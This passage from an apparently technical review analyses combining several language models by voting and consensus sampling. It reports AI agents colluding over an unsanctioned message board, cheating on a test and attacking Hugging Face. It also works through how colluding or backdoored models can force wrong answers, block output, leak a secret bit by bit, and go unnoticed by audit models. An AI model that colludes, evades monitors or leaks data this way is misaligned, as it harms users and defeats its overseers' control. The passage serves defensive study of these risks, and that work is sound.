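| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others, so the differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company agreed more often, but on HELM, accuracy had a larger effect. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of their joint errors. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agree on about 74%. Sharing a company adds only two percentage points. A user who picks the best model from each of several developers is therefore likely to get models that share many of their remaining errors.

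Newer models show the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for Gemini alone. The models' average accuracy was about 75%. If they had erred independently, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time, so the weaker models alone don't explain the vote's poor result.

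When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though this figure may be somewhat inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user couldn't tell which one from the votes. Voting was still more accurate than 11 of the 15 models, so it would have helped a user who didn't know which model was best.

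Models can make the same errors even without shared training data. Some of the hardest questions in the Colombian test referred to a document missing from the prompt, or to a court ruling issued after the models were trained. Models also tended to miss questions whose correct answer was "both" or "none of the above". A new model from an unrelated developer could easily fail on the same questions.

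Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports highly correlated errors in forecasting. Three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro contrasts this with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

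However, the measure exaggerates how much the models share. Spiro defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two models that always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception, because the same outcome is subtracted in both errors. The models' common bias is better evidence of shared misconceptions. All three overestimated the chance of a "yes", by an average of 7, 12 and 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts leaves a bias of 11 points, which is larger than Claude's alone.

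### The effective number of models

Suppose n models each estimate a number. Their errors average zero, have the same variance σ², and have a correlation of ρ between any two models. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For independent models ρ is zero, and the variance is σ²/n. A correlated group is therefore as good as a smaller independent group of size

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

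This formula for the effective number of models goes back to Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling in the 1960s. As n grows, the effective number levels off at 1/ρ.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, applied it to Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up exactly. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 openly available models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and measured errors in powers of ten. Errors had a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same model and 0.591 between answers from different models. At 0.591, 30 models count as 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591) = 1.65:

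| Correlation between errors | 3 models | 7 models | 30 models | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.18 | 4.41 | 5.00 |
| 0.591 (different models) | 1.37 | 1.54 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 0.906 (same model) | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Three rounds of debate among models reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged.

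All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this tendency explained only about a sixth of the shared error. Mistakes in the answer key also explained little of it. The models were small, and Fermi questions are unusual because errors can span many powers of ten, so 0.591 may not hold for other tasks.

Also, the formula applies to averages, not votes. The seven-model vote described earlier was right 96.7% of the time when each model was independently right 80% of the time. Suppose instead that all seven share a misconception on a tenth of the questions and err independently on the rest, with each model still right 80% of the time overall. The vote is then right only 89.6% of the time, and adding more models with the same misconception cannot raise this above 90%.

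### Unanimous wrong answers

A higher quorum doesn't help with a misconception that every model shares. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied the extreme case, in which all the votes come from one model. Their system asked Qwen3-8B each medical question eight times. On the MedQA benchmark, all eight first answers agreed on 746 questions (59%), and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder benchmark, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

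These rates don't apply to eight different models. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5, so at most 5% of their unanimous votes were wrong. The subjects differ, but agreement between different models seems likely to be more reliable than agreement between copies.

Wang and colleagues propose ProbeGuard, a way to test a unanimous answer. The system searches for documents that contradict the answer, shows them to the model, and has it answer eight more times. The majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the original was wrong, depending on the benchmark, but in only 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it was correct. Irrelevant documents had almost no effect, so the changes evidently depended on what the documents said.

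Most wrong answers still went undetected. ProbeGuard also checks whether the eight explanations support each other, and combines the two checks into a score for deciding when to abstain. With one setting, the system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and was wrong on 9.0% of those, compared with 13.4% if it had answered them all. The improvement is modest given that checking took a median of 114 seconds, compared with 72 seconds to generate the original answers. Checking also requires a collection of reliable documents.

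### When diverse models help

If models' errors are independent, the best group consists of the most accurate models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves this for questions with two possible answers. If errors are correlated, a less accurate model can be the better addition because it is right on different questions. In one of the paper's examples, a group of GPT models with an average accuracy of 81% got a medical question wrong, while a mixed group with an average of 72% got it right. The paper's method selects models by how much new information each adds, and it outperformed choosing by accuracy on three benchmarks.

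Diversity has a limit, though. Turkmen and colleagues assume that a hidden factor, such as the difficulty of the question, affects every model. With any number of models, the error rate can't fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where α is the accuracy of each model, ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine whether models err, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time, the limit is 6% if ρ is 0.3 and 14% if ρ is 0.6. (This ρ is not comparable with the 0.591 for Fermi questions, which measures errors directly.)

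In the Fermi results, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of a single model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the best model.

Mixing models is therefore most useful when they are about equally accurate, or when the user doesn't know which one is best. If one model is clearly better and the user trusts it, giving weaker models an equal vote will probably make the result worse. A weaker model from another developer can still help guard against malice, because it is unlikely to contain the same backdoor, and accuracy benchmarks don't measure this benefit.

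Consensus sampling does not require independent errors, because its risk bound uses only the average risk of the safe models. But correlation between errors still affects how close the actual risk comes to the bound. If two safe models tend to write different vulnerable programs, each gives the other's program a low probability, so the aggregator is more likely to reject both. The aggregator is more likely to output a vulnerable program that both models tend to write.

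### What a coalition can do

Colluders can try to get their own answer returned, prevent the group from returning any answer, or delay it. The table shows how many colluders each attack requires in a group of seven. The numbers apply when the honest models agree on the correct answer and, for consensus sampling, when they also have identical distributions and would almost never write the colluders' text.

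| Method | Colluders needed to put through their answer | Colluders needed to block every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vote, four matching answers required | 4 | 4 |
| Vote, five matching answers required | 5 | 3 |
| Consensus sampling, s = 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Consensus sampling, s = 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Median of scores | 4 | Not possible |
| Mean of scores | Each moves it by up to a seventh of the scale | Not possible |
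| Leader-based exchange, quorum of five | 3, by making honest members accept conflicting answers | 3 |

In a vote among k models with quorum q, it takes q colluders to put through an answer and k − q + 1 to block one. For consensus sampling with parameter s, the numbers are k − s + 1 and s. In both cases the two numbers add up to k + 1, so a setting that makes one attack harder makes the other easier. Fewer colluders can put through an answer in a leader-based exchange, because it has no trusted aggregator. Three colluders who belong to two quorums can vote for a different answer in each.

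In consensus sampling, one extra colluder can make a large difference. With s = 4, R = 4 and three colluders who put all their probability on one flawed text, the four lowest probabilities for that text all come from honest models, so the aggregator almost never returns it. The colluders can only make the system abstain more often, in 32% of requests. With a fourth colluder, one of the four lowest probabilities is 1, and their average is 0.25. The four colluders also give every sound answer a probability of zero, so the aggregator never returns one. The user receives the flawed text in 68% of requests and nothing in the rest.

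Smaller coalitions can also benefit from mistakes by honest models. In a vote that requires four matching answers, three colluders get their chosen wrong answer accepted whenever one honest model gives the same answer by mistake.

Shared errors among honest models can hurt the colluders. In the earlier vote with two colluders among seven models, the correct answer won 73.7% of the time when the honest models erred independently. If the honest models share a misconception on a tenth of the questions but are still 80% accurate overall, the correct answer wins 81.2% of the time. The honest models then make fewer mistakes on the other questions, so the colluders get less help there. An attacker who can choose the question is in a stronger position, because they need no colluders on a question that all the honest models get wrong.

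Colluders who stay silent can delay a vote or consensus sampling by at most one time limit, but in a leader-based exchange each colluding leader can add another time limit to the delay. Colluders in a debate can prevent agreement until the group reaches the maximum number of rounds.

### Several services, one base model

All these thresholds assume that the user knows how many separate members the group has. Companies often build services on a model that someone else trained, and users may not know which model it is. If three of five services use the same base model, a backdoor in that model gives an attacker three members. This can happen even if the services never communicate and their operators are honest.

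A vote among the five would then go 3–2 to the wrong answer whenever the backdoor is active. Consensus sampling with s = 3 also fails. If the three services always write the same flawed text and the honest models almost never would, the average of the three lowest probabilities for that text is one third. Over four rounds, the user receives the flawed text about 80% of the time.

The remedy is to count base models instead of services. If the aggregator averages the three related services' probabilities and treats them as one member, the group has three members, two of them safe. The correct answer then wins a vote 2–1, and consensus sampling with s = 2 almost never returns the flawed text.

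Finding out which services are related is harder. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related. Agreement this close is a good reason to treat two services as one member until their operators explain it. But comparing wrong answers can miss related services, because further training can change a model's answers without removing a backdoor.

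Consensus sampling also gives users a reason to choose related services, whose outputs overlap more than those of unrelated ones. A user who chooses models to reduce abstention may therefore end up with several versions of the same model.

Open networks have a further problem because new members can join while the system is running. Yang and colleagues point out that a claim such as "safe if fewer than a third of members are malicious" is incomplete unless the system defines who counts as a member. If one operator can register ten members, the share of malicious members is a poor measure of the number of attackers.

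### What colluders can leak through consensus sampling

Colluders may want to leak a secret, such as a user's card number, instead of putting through a wrong answer. Consensus sampling limits them to log₂(R + 1) bits per response, because they can influence only which of R candidates from the safe models is returned, if any. In the proof by Kalai and colleagues, a selector that knows every model's probabilities goes through these candidates in order and accepts each one with probability

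sum of the s lowest probabilities / sum of the safe models' probabilities

In the example with three programs, the two safe models write A with an average probability of 0.45. The two lowest probabilities for A, 0 and 0.40, add up to 0.40, and the safe models' probabilities add up to 0.90, so the selector accepts A with probability 0.40 / 0.90 ≈ 0.444. One round therefore returns A with probability 0.45 × 0.444 ≈ 0.20, the same as in the real algorithm.

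The limit applies to the coalition as a whole, so three colluding models can't leak more than a single model could, as long as s models are safe.

With R = 4 the limit is 2.32 bits per response, so leaking the 67-bit card number from the image test takes at least 67 / 2.32 = 28.9, or 29 responses:

| R | Most bits per response | Fewest responses for 67 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 67 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 29 |
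| 45 | 5.52 | 13 |
| 700 | 9.45 | 8 |

All these figures are worst cases. Users might need larger values of R when models seldom agree, so a group with little overlap can also leak more per response.

Leakage is also gradual. If the secret is random and neither the prompts nor the safe models reveal anything about it, someone who has read 20 responses with R = 4 has at most about a one in 1.5 million chance of guessing it. After 25 responses, the limit is about one in 500. An assistant that answers dozens of requests a day could reach 29 responses within hours. To keep total leakage below 40 bits, the user would have to stop after 17 responses.

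Lowering R helps less than it appears to in the table. In the three-program example with R = 1, each response carries at most 1 bit, but 55% of requests return no answer. The limit is therefore 2.2 bits per answer delivered, compared with 2.5 bits for R = 4.

Resending a prompt every time the system abstains also weakens the risk bound, because it effectively raises R. With R = 4, up to ten attempts allow up to 40 rounds, which raises the bound from four to 40 times the average risk of the safe models. An application that retries automatically may do this without the user noticing, so it should count all attempts towards one limit.

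### Evidence that models coordinate

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated on a large scale without being told to. They used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the incident. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done between 26 June and 13 July.

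OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports METR's finding that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. Their original aim was to cheat on the test. They also divided up the work. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 sampled agents had received work that could be traced to it.

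The 700 participants were about 58% of the agents on the board, more than any protocol based on an honest majority can tolerate. A user who assumes a maximum number of colluders in a group of models therefore has to consider that the coalition may grow while the system runs. Voting also depends on models answering without seeing each other's work, and the incident shows that an operator can wrongly believe that they do.

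But these agents all came from one developer and were not part of a voting system, so the incident doesn't show that models from competing developers would collude, or that models would coordinate to corrupt a combined answer. Models also have far fewer opportunities to communicate when an aggregator sends each one a single request, with no tools or network access, than when they work for days in a test environment.

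A second case suggests that the first was not a one-off. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published in September 2026 by Sydney Von Arx and colleagues, describes about 18,000 posts in which agents shared answers to web research tasks on a public site. Von Arx and colleagues think this group was probably separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, which is weaker evidence of their origin than company records would be.

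Auditing such a group is difficult. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, because they didn't have time to read the records by hand. They did not notice it lying about the evidence, but wrote that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change.

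An auditing model related to the models it checks may also miss errors that don't come from collusion. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if the judge would have given the same one. This effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or family. An audit of possible collusion should therefore use at least one model from another company and have people check a sample of the findings.

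Yang and colleagues note that an auditor who monitors only one member may miss behaviour spread across several. Monitoring the whole system solves this, but the auditor then holds everyone's sensitive data and becomes another component the user has to trust.

### Tests against coordinated attackers

Most experiments on combining models have used independent faults or a single attacker:

| Method | Faults or attackers in the test | Coordinated? |
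|---|---|---|
| Six Sigma Agent | Independent errors, in a formula | No |
| RoPoLL | Corrupt scores at random places | No |
| TRUST | Votes flipped at random | No |
| CP-WBFT | Weaker models that gave their best answers | No |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | One adversary | No |
| ProbeGuard | Errors that one model repeats | No |
| Consensus sampling | One unsafe source | Only in the proof, which covers any coalition of up to k − s models |
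| Taking turns on a shared answer | Several members prompted towards a wrong answer | Partly: they could change their minds |
| Filter for extreme numbers | Up to four attackers who pushed towards the ends of the scale | Partly: they did not know about the filter |
| DecentLLMs | Evaluators who all favoured one malicious worker | Yes: it withstood six of 15 but not seven |
| Xu and colleagues' agreement protocol | Two agents who voted together to force a tie | Yes: the attack worked and led to a new rule |
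| Reliable Consensus Sampling | Simulated colluders | Yes, but they probably did not target its final phase |

Of the attacks marked "yes", only the forced tie clearly exploited a weakness in the rule it targeted. A real coalition could study a published protocol to find such a weakness.

The guarantees for voting and consensus sampling hold against any strategy as long as their assumptions are met, so they don't depend on such tests.

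For the other methods, success against random faults is weak evidence of resistance to a coalition. Suppose TRUST assigns five auditors to each of 20 segments and requires every segment to pass. Three colluders assigned to the same segment can reject it and block the whole trace with 3 of the 100 votes. Three votes flipped at random would all fall on the same segment only about once in 800 attempts.
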